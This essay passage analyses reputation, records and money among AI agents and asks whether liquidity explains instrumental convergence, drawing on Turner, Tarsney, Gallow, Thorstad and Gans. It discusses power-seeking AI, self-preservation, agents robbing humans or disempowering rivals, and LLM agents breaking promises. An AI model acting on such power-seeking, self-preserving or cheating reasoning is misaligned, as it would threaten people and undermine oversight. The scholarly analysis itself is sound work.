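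In some economies, records may also do things that money can't. A trader who was always willing to give but never met anyone who wanted his goods would have no money. A complete record would show that he had done nothing wrong, so other traders could still give him what he needed.

In the simple token economy from the discussion of fiat money, half of the traders have a token and nobody can carry more than one. A buyer gets the good he wants only if he has a token and the seller doesn't, which happens in a quarter of the cases, whereas with perfect records he gets it every time. Money does badly here partly because of the one-token limit.

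We can also calculate how good the records need to be. Suppose that everyone gives to traders in good standing and that a trader who refuses, and whose refusal becomes known, gets nothing ever again. In each period, a trader in good standing has a 1 in 10 chance of receiving a good worth 3, and the same chance of having to make one at a cost of 1. The average gain of 0.2 per period is worth 4 today at a discount rate of 5%. Refusing to give saves 1 now, so a seller should give if

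(chance that others learn of a refusal) × 4 > 1

The records have to catch at least 25% of refusals. If each trader also has a 10% chance per period of leaving the economy permanently, good standing is worth only 1.2, and the records have to catch at least 83% of refusals. If they catch fewer, some other arrangement, such as money, has to give sellers a reason to part with their goods.

So money should matter less where records are good and identities last, and more among strangers. A village shop may let regular customers pay at the end of the month but ask a passing traveller for cash. The students who used worthless tickets with anonymous partners also fit this pattern, although they seem to have valued the tickets as more than a record.

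The contents of an AI agent's record matter as well as its length. *Money versus memory* studies records of a trader's own past actions and opportunities, without those of the trader's partners. Even a record of the very recent past can make money unnecessary if it includes opportunities. If it lists only actions, money may still be needed, because others can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of opportunity to help. A list of an AI agent's completed jobs has the same gap, because it omits the jobs the agent turned down and any it abandoned before a customer wrote a review.

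### Language models with reputations

Language models can use records of past behavior to decide whom to help, though not all of them do it well. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which the recipient of a gift gains more than the donor gives up. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated others, and successful strategies passed to later generations. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than groups based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups based on GPT-4o. All three models are old, but the differences between them suggest that giving agents a record doesn't guarantee they will use it.

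In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Siyue Ren and colleagues studied agents that formed opinions of each other from direct dealings and gossip, and could cut off partners they distrusted. They reported that cooperation lasted under this system and exploitative agents became isolated. Some of the benefit may have come from the freedom to choose partners rather than from reputation.

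Zhang and Shang's agents also behaved as if their records mattered. In one election, an agent offered another a job in return for support, won, and gave all three jobs to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In 18 cases across the 24 worlds, an agent admitted a failure, withdrew, and stayed out of the next election. These agents may have been protecting their reputations, but language models also apologise readily when nothing depends on it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some agents that nobody would see their record, then compare how often they kept their promises with the rest.

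### Buying and selling a good name

An agent can turn its reputation into money fastest by cheating someone who trusts it. It gains at once but loses the reputation, which would otherwise have benefited it gradually through better terms on each deal. Cheating is most tempting for an agent that is about to stop working, because it has no future deals to lose.

David Kreps described a way around this problem in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). A business's name can outlast its owner, and the owner can sell it. Suppose that each owner of a repair shop runs it for one year. An honest owner earns $100,000 and a cheat earns $150,000, and customers avoid any shop whose name has ever belonged to a cheat. An owner who couldn't sell the name would cheat, so sensible customers would stay away from the start. If the owner can sell the name, honesty earns more as long as an unspoiled name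 sells for more than $50,000. The next owner will pay that much because the name brings in $100,000 and can be sold again a year later.

A name in this example is like Kiyotaki and Wright's worthless token, since each buyer counts on being able to resell it. If owners expected names to be worthless next year, they would all cheat their customers this year, the customers would leave, and names would lose their value right away. Reputation can therefore become fairly liquid, but only if people expect names to keep selling.

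In *What's in a Name?* (1999), Steven Tadelis showed that business names have a price when customers can't see them change hands, but that a market in which only good workers buy good names can't be an equilibrium. A good name attracts customers immediately whoever owns it, so bad workers want to buy one too. In a 2002 paper, Tadelis found that a market for names gives owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as young owners have, and that letting customers see the sales can make people worse off overall.

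Someone who bought an AI agent's trusted name could put a cheaper model behind it. Customers might notice only after several bad jobs, especially if the new model did easy work as well as the old one. If customers came to expect such swaps, they would pay less for the services of any agent with a good name, so the name would be worth less.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent that can easily get a new name may not need to protect its old one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, analyses this problem for internet users. In its model, people play a cooperation game with many partners and can change their names at will. Much cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have established themselves. This wastes some opportunities to cooperate, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly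 better when people occasionally make mistakes.

A good record is worth no more to an agent than it would cost to replace. Suppose an established agent earns $100 per job, while an agent with a new name earns $60 for each of its first 20 jobs. Replacing a name then costs $800 in lost earnings. An agent that could cheat a customer out of $500 would do better to stay honest, but one that could take $1,000 would profit by cheating and starting again under a new name. If customers treated newcomers as well as established agents, an established name would be worth nothing to its owner.

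Software agents can make it easier to build a reputation under a new name. An operator could run 50 agents under new names at once and have them hire one another for small jobs. Customers could respond by requiring a record of more or larger jobs, or a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. If customers required a deposit, an agent without a trusted name would need money before it could start work.

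As an alternative, Friedman and Resnick suggested giving people free pseudonyms that they can't replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person only one, without being able to link it to the person. For this to work with AI agents, the intermediary would have to decide what counts as one agent.

### Whose record is it?

Someone can copy an AI agent, update it or give it a new name. A reputation could belong to the *instance* (one running copy with its own memory), the *model* that many instances share, or the *operator* (the person or company that runs them).

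| Record belongs to | After copying | After an update | After a change of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | Every copy can claim the same past | Old jobs may not predict new ones | A bad record disappears |
| The model | One record covers all the copies | The new version may need a new record | Customers need proof of which model they are dealing with |
| The operator | One record covers all its agents | The record continues, even if the work gets worse | The operator keeps its record if it has a legal identity |

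A model's record can be very large, because millions of people may use the same model. But customers learn less from it than they would from the same number of jobs done by different people. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out. If one copy mishandles an unusual contract, the others probably will too, even if the model has a perfect record on a million ordinary ones. Instructions and tools also vary between instances, so customers may learn little about a particular agent from its model's record.

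A shared record can also weaken each copy's reason to be honest. Suppose 1,000 copies share a record, and one copy can gain $50 by cheating. If customers find out, each copy loses 20 cents in future earnings, or $200 in total. A copy that cares only about its own task still gains $49.80. If the copies pursue the same final goal and pool their earnings, they lose $150. Copies of one model that work for different customers might therefore neglect a reputation that copies with a common goal would protect.

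Records are also of little use if agents can alter them. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 result by Pei on groups whose members can manipulate their own records. In these groups, cooperation always breaks down if members stay for a very long time, but can sometimes survive if they stay for a moderate time. An AI agent could in principle stay indefinitely. Even accurate records can do harm if they last too long, because customers may crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. Hadfield and Koh suggest that erasing some records might prevent this.

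For now, the operator is the easiest of the three for a customer to identify and sue. Hadfield and Koh note that governments created legal identities because, as trade and cities grew, people could no longer rely on knowing each other. As early as the 4th century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its subjects, partly to tax them. AI agents have no comparable registration system yet. One option is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything it does. Another is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, which would require them to have assets a court could seize.

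If the law makes operators responsible for their agents, customers have good reason to judge an agent by its operator's record. The agent would then benefit from a reputation it couldn't take elsewhere. If it left its operator, even with its model and memories intact, others would have no record to judge it by and would probably make it pay in advance.

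## Whether liquidity explains instrumental convergence

Whatever its goal, an agent that strangers have no reason to trust must pay them with something they already accept. Liquidity therefore looks like a natural explanation of instrumental convergence, since agents may want thousands of different things and one liquid asset buys most of them. The explanation works only if certain assumptions about both the agents and the asset are true.

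### The argument in four premises

The liquidity hypothesis rests on four premises:

1. Agents are unsure what they will need, and expect to know more by the time they have to choose.
2. Some resource converts cheaply into most of the things they might need.
3. AI agents can trade on those terms.
4. They gain more by holding the resource than by spending it now.

If all four premises are true, agents with different goals hold the same resource. The second premise describes the economy, but the other three can be true of some agents and false of others. If each of those three is true of 80% of agents, independently of the others, all three are true of only 51% of agents, so only about half would converge on the resource.

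### Uncertainty about the world

Kreps's diner values flexibility because she doesn't know what she will want to eat. An AI agent with a fixed final goal could still need flexibility because its first plan might fail, as Levinstein and Rushing (2023) explain in *Robustness and Resource Control*. Two travellers are both certain they want to get to the airport and take the same bus, but only one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, that traveller can still get there.

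Suppose the bus has a 10% chance of breaking down, a taxi costs $40, and missing the flight costs $400. Carrying $40 is then worth 0.1 × ($400 − $40) = $36, even though the traveller will probably bring the money home. Uncertainty about which means will work is therefore enough for the first premise, even if the agent is sure of its goal.

But money is only one way to prepare for a breakdown. The traveller could leave two hours early, or start with the train, which leaves time to switch to a taxi. Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents will converge on robust plans, but not necessarily on any particular resource such as money. What makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A car is a good precaution only for someone who can drive, and money does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. Their example AI, which wants to calculate digits of pi, might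 protect its supply of chips by keeping the chip-making economy healthy, without owning any factories.

Holding money has an advantage over buying remedies in advance when many different things could go wrong. Suppose an agent faces five possible problems, each with an independent 10% chance of occurring and each needing a different $40 remedy. Buying all five remedies in advance costs $200. An agent that holds $80 can buy any two when it needs them, which is enough 99% of the time. If only one problem is likely, the agent may do better to buy the remedy now, especially if the price will jump when everyone else needs it too.

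### What converts, and for whom

The second premise doesn't require a resource that can buy everything, and the limits on what money can buy mostly apply to chips too. Money is harder to compare with direct control over people and institutions. Levinstein and Rushing observe that nearly everyone would accept an easy $10 million, while many people would actively avoid becoming President of the United States. A president can do things that no private fortune could pay for, but the job would get in the way of a career in professional baseball or a quiet life. Money rarely gets in the way of its owner's other plans, which is a reason to expect more agents to converge on money than on high office.

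The third premise is weakest for current AI agents, because sellers can refuse to deal with them and the money they control belongs to someone else. An agent could trade through its owner, but then any reserve would be in the owner's account.

This premise also suggests a test, which is to cut a group of agents off from trade after giving them enough warning to prepare. If they held the same things because of liquidity, their holdings should now differ. The wheat agent would stock up on laboratory supplies, and Omohundro's chess robot would buy its chess books while it still could. If they held the same things because those things have many uses, their holdings should change much less, since both agents would still want electricity and chips.

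### Holding a resource or trying to get more

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that a resource can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many of a person's aims, yet few people try to become one, because it would take too much of their time and they would probably fail. Levinstein and Rushing make a similar point about a mathematician who wants to prove important theorems. She would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend a large part of her life getting rich.

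Both examples are about acquiring money, but an agent that already has $100 doesn't have to work to keep it in dollars. It only gives up what it could have bought or earned with the money in the meantime, which may be a small loss if the year ahead is uncertain. So the liquidity argument mostly holds despite this objection.

The liquidity argument still holds because it makes a narrower prediction than Omohundro and Bostrom did. They predicted that agents would try to get more resources, while the liquidity argument predicts only the form in which agents will keep the resources they have. One agent might keep a reserve of $80 and want no more, while another tries to accumulate $80 billion, and both could hold all of it in dollars. They would have converged on the same asset, but only the second would be seeking ever more resources, which is the behaviour that worries AI safety researchers.

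### Two kinds of ignorance

Levinstein and Rushing separate three things that people mean when they say that an AI agent would seek power:

- *Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, including other people's work. Presidents and the heads of large companies have a lot of it.
- *Goal robust power* is being well placed to achieve one particular goal even if circumstances change. A chess player who controls the centre of the board has it, without yet knowing how the game will end.
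- *Goal agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which of them the agent has.

An agent wants goal-robust power because it is uncertain about its own future, and this uncertainty creates a demand for liquidity. Goal-agnostic power depends instead on what an observer doesn't know about the agent. Instrumental convergence is a way of making predictions despite the observer's ignorance.

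The two kinds can occur separately, and the table shows what an observer could predict about an agent in each case.

| | The agent knows what it will need | The agent doesn't know what it will need |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer knows its goal** | It buys the thing it needs, such as steel wire | It keeps something liquid, in an amount that depends on its risks |
| **The observer doesn't know its goal** | It buys something, but the observer can't tell what | It keeps something liquid, whatever its goal is |

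The liquidity hypothesis is a prediction about the bottom right cell, where both kinds of ignorance are present. Bostrom's argument that agents would seek survival requires only the observer's ignorance. A paperclip machine that knows exactly how much wire it will use next year still has to exist next year to use it, and a machine with different plans also has to exist to carry them out.

None of this establishes that agents would seek resource control power, the kind people mainly fear. Levinstein and Rushing recommend staying agnostic about that unless we know the agent's goal and how it could be achieved. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. Whether a liquid reserve gives an agent this kind of power depends largely on its size. An agent with $80 billion could hire a workforce or buy up a scarce material, but $80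 would give it no control over anyone.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* contains the best-known theorems about agents whose goals we don't know. The central idea is to count goals by swapping rewards between outcomes. For example, an agent at a fork in a path can go left to reach one place where it can stay, or right to choose between two such places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three places, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right.

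Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an agent can choose between two sets of options, and the larger set includes a copy of the smaller one. At least as many ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the states the agent could reach will favour the larger set as the smaller one. They also prove a similar result in favour of staying alive, for agents that care about their average reward over a very long time. In Pac-Man, for example, a player that lets a ghost catch it reaches a single final state, while one that escapes can still reach thousands.

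The theorems concern options and survival. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, by extrapolation, that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their model has no market and can't easily represent what makes an asset liquid, as the wheat agent's choice shows.

Suppose money loses half its value on conversion. An agent with the laboratory booking ends up with a full set of tests, while an agent with money can end up with half a set of tests, half a field trial or half the satellite images. If four different rewards are assigned to these four outcomes, money allows the best one in three quarters of the possible assignments. The proportion would be the same if money lost 5% or 95%, because the count includes goals for which half a set of tests is better than a full set. The theorem is correct, but liquidity depends largely on conversion losses, which don't affect this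 count.

Thorstad has a related objection. Suppose engineers replaced an agent's "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which it could only count sheep. The agent could move freely within this network but never leave. Since the network offers so many options, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If agents did behave this way, they would be easy to make safe. It is more natural to expect a clever agent to see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would choose.

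The same problem affects claims about liquid assets. A gift card for a paint shop with 1,000 shades offers more options than cash in a village with 50 things for sale. Most people would still choose the cash, because they care about how different the options are.

Thorstad also doubts that a claim about "most goals" is much evidence about an agent's actual goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a busy road could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. The reply is that we have good evidence about most people's values and much less about a future AI's. The weight the counting argument deserves therefore depends on how reliably training gives AI agents the goals their developers intended, which the theorems don't address.

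### Where the rankings stop

Tarsney compares positions by the probability distributions over outcomes that each lets an agent choose from. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it improves on the other position in every direction, almost every such agent will choose it, even if that means accepting some loss or risk. These results cover survival and free information reasonably well, because an agent that survives can usually get the result of being switched off by doing nothing, and an agent with new information can always ignore it.

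Money is harder to rank. Suppose an agent must choose between money and the laboratory booking, and can leave either one unused. If money can buy any of the three kinds of work without fail, it ranks higher because it offers everything the booking does and two more options. If every purchase has a 10% chance of failing, money no longer offers everything the booking does, because only the booking guarantees tests.

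None of Tarsney's four proposed rankings puts either one first after this change, even if the chance of failure is one in a million. This seems too strict, since such a small risk would hardly affect a real choice, but it shows how much the positive results depend on one option being at least as good in every respect.

When the rankings give no answer, the prediction depends on which goals are common, as with Tarsney's choice between the veto and the boost. In this example:

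- An easy-to-please agent likes all three kinds of work about equally and mainly wants to avoid getting nothing. It takes the booking, because money adds a 10% risk.
- A hard-to-please agent wants only one kind of work. If a third of these agents want each kind, two thirds of them take the money.

Even the agents that take the money would spend it immediately, since they know what they want.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any goal. Power close to absolute is nearly as attractive, so almost all agents would prefer it to almost any alternative if they had to give up little enough to get it. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky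 and nobody can get close to absolute power.

Liquidity matters mainly when an agent is one of many with similar strength, because it then has to trade for much of what it wants. So liquidity may help to predict what agents hold in the situations where Tarsney expects convergence on power to be a weak guide. It can't explain the case where convergence on power is strongest, because an agent with near-absolute power doesn't need a seller to accept its money.

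### Weaker biases in random agents

Gallow starts from similar assumptions and reaches more sceptical conclusions. One reason is that Gallow lets agents care about how they get a result as well as about the result itself. An agent that wants to calculate pi might also prefer not to interrupt its calculations to gather resources. If such an agent has random desires and only two options in a one-off decision, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases:

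- Agents are somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, they are more likely to keep their present desires than to change them.
- They are more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking, developing technology or even surviving.

The third bias, towards choices that allow more choices later, is the closest to liquidity. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are five prizes and the agent's desires are random, today's prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it usually waits. Money similarly lets an agent wait. But the first bias, towards choices that leave less to chance, seems to favour spending the money, because an agent that books laboratory tests today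 knows what it will get, while one that keeps its money leaves more open.

A bias towards possible choices can also favour risk over security. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it survives. Because roulette can lead to more decisions, an agent with random desires may well be more likely to play. It might likewise pass up a safe reserve for a risky investment that could open many opportunities, which is almost the opposite of a precautionary motive.

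These biases may also be small. Gallow compares them with people's fondness for round numbers. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Even if agents do converge in this sense, we could still be almost unable to predict what an individual agent will do.

The models of Turner, Tarsney and Gallow all use random goals to represent the observer's ignorance, while the agents themselves know what they want. This limits what we can learn from them about liquidity. A theorem about liquid holdings would need a model that also has agents that learn what they need over time, prices for converting one thing into another, and other agents to trade with.

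### From useful to pursued

Thorstad divides the case for dangerous power-seeking into three claims of increasing strength. The first is that some things would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would likely pursue those things. The third is that these agents would pursue them to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. People often argue for the first claim and then assume one of the others.

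Liquidity helps most with the step from the first claim to the second. An agent may refuse to steal money because it also cares about honesty or other people's welfare, but keeping its existing savings in dollars rarely conflicts with those values. So we can predict that an agent would hold something liquid without assuming that it is ruthless.

Liquidity gives little support to the third claim. The precautionary motive leads an agent to hold a finite reserve, with each additional dollar worth less than the one before. An agent would need another reason to want everything, such as a goal that always benefits from more resources. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has such a goal, but it wants more matter because of that goal, not because of liquidity.

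### An agent with nobody to trade with

Liquidity doesn't explain instrumental convergence, because agents can converge on resources even when they have no one to trade with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show this with a simple world made of regions filled with bits, each of which is 0, 1 or disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves that bit permanently disordered. It can spend the energy to change another bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but only in some regions.

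Suppose a region that the agent doesn't care about has ten usable bits, and there are ten 0s elsewhere. The agent burns the ten bits to turn all ten 0s into 1s. It would do much the same whichever other regions it cared about. Agents with different goals would therefore all strip the region for energy, even though there is no market or money. The usefulness of energy for many different goals fully explains this.

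The agent keeps no lasting reserve, though, because nothing in this world is uncertain. It acquires energy only to get more 1s. This example therefore supports Bostrom's prediction that agents will acquire resources, but it doesn't show which ones they would hold for later.

### An agent that owns everything

An agent that owned all the world's resources would have nobody to buy from, so money would be useless to it. But flexibility would still be valuable, because the agent might be unsure what it would need. It would get that flexibility from materials with many uses. For example, it could keep some steel in ingots instead of pressing it all into car doors, and leave fuel unburned until it knew what to power.

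Bostrom expected that a mature superintelligence could turn matter and energy into almost anything. The more an agent can make for itself, the less it needs to hold things others will accept in trade. Liquidity should therefore matter less as an agent becomes self-sufficient, even if it seeks more resources.

### An agent with a deadline

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery. Turner and colleagues give a mathematical version, in which an agent that completely discounts the future cares only about the next state it reaches. If rewards are random, it is just as likely to take the path with few later options as the path with many.

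An agent whose only goal is to get something done by Friday may need a reserve of money on Monday, when plenty could still go wrong, but should have none left by Friday night. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether agents hold money, depending on whether they measured this agent's holdings at the start or the end of the week.

A deadline also makes liquidity more important for any reserve the agent keeps. If the agent needs a replacement part by Thursday, a house that takes three months to sell for a good price is little help. Short deadlines should lead agents to hold fewer resources overall but keep a larger share of them in a form they can use at once.

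### An agent that can take what it wants

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from their model that agents trade and cooperate only while this gets them more than force would. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models that choice with a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always benefits from more resources takes everything, so it doesn't need money.

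If becoming stronger requires resources, the AI might stop before it can rob everyone. Suppose people own 100 units between them, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and becoming strong enough to rob the weakest share y of them requires 40y² units. Each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses, so it robs everyone, uses 40 units and keeps 60. If strength requires twice as much, 80y², the AI stops after robbing the weakest 62.5% of people. It takes 62.5 units, uses about 31 and keeps about 31, whereas robbing everyone would leave it with only 20. It would have to trade with the strongest 37.5%, and liquidity would matter only in those trades.

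Gans then argues that an AI might choose not to build up such power. Suppose a paperclip-making AI can become stronger only by creating a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would have a different goal and would soon be stronger than its creator, so it could take the paperclip maker's resources too. The paperclip maker would face the same control problem that humans face with AI, so it would do better not to create the second AI. It would then have to get its resources through voluntary trade.

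In that outcome, liquidity matters to the paperclip maker just as it does to other traders. But the argument holds only if the AI can't become stronger by itself, and Gans accepts that it fails if an AI can improve while keeping its original goal. An agent might also be able to gain power without creating an AI with a different goal, by running more copies of itself that all want paperclips. It therefore seems unwise to expect peaceful trade on the basis of this argument, although it does identify a real risk in delegating power.

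### An agent that wants to stop its rivals

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders benefited from locking away ramps that the other team would have used to reach them. The hiders could not use or sell the ramps themselves, so neither generality of use nor liquidity explains why they took control of them.

Liquid assets are usually bad for obstructing a rival, because the rival can get more of them elsewhere. If a rival needs ten GPUs next month, leasing ten hardly slows it down when a thousand are for rent, but stops it when there are only ten. An agent that wants to obstruct others should hold assets that are scarce and hard to replace. These are often expensive to resell, so the liquidity hypothesis may predict the wrong asset in this case.

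How often agents would have a motive to weaken others depends on how much their goals conflict. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each has complete power over the order, and none gains by weakening the others. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person's power to decide would limit everyone else's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of when power-seeking agents would also tend to disempower others.

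### What liquidity covers on Bostrom's list

Liquidity bears more directly on resource acquisition than on the other four of Bostrom's convergent means. It helps explain why an agent that trades under uncertainty would keep its reserve as money rather than as laboratory bookings or steel wire. It doesn't explain why the agent in the world of bits collects energy, why a paperclip maximizer would acquire more matter than it already has, or why Zhang and Shang's agents kept competing for the power to assign jobs.

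Liquidity doesn't explain self-preservation. Survival is valuable to an agent because of what it can do while it exists, not because it could sell its existence to others. An agent can use money to pay for electricity, but it can't spend anything once it has stopped for good. It might still agree to be switched off in exchange for enough of what it values. If someone offered a paperclip maximizer a billion paperclips to shut down, and it expected to make only a million by continuing, it should accept if it trusts the buyer.

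Liquidity also has nothing to do with why an agent would keep its goals. Gallow considers an agent that will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. The change makes no difference if the agent already prefers *a*, and makes things worse if it prefers *b*. If the agent also cares about the change itself, it compares the one result of changing with the better of the two results of not changing. If its feelings about all three results are random and independent, it keeps its desires two times in three, whether or not it can trade.

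Liquidity only partly explains why agents would converge on cognitive enhancement and better technology. An agent can buy computing time, a better model or a licence for a new process, so a liquid reserve helps it get them. But it wants them for what they do, and would want them even if it had no one to trade with.

Liquidity does give an agent an additional reason to want information. Finding out which kind of work is best helps the wheat agent while it still has money, but not once it has committed to a laboratory booking it can't change or resell.
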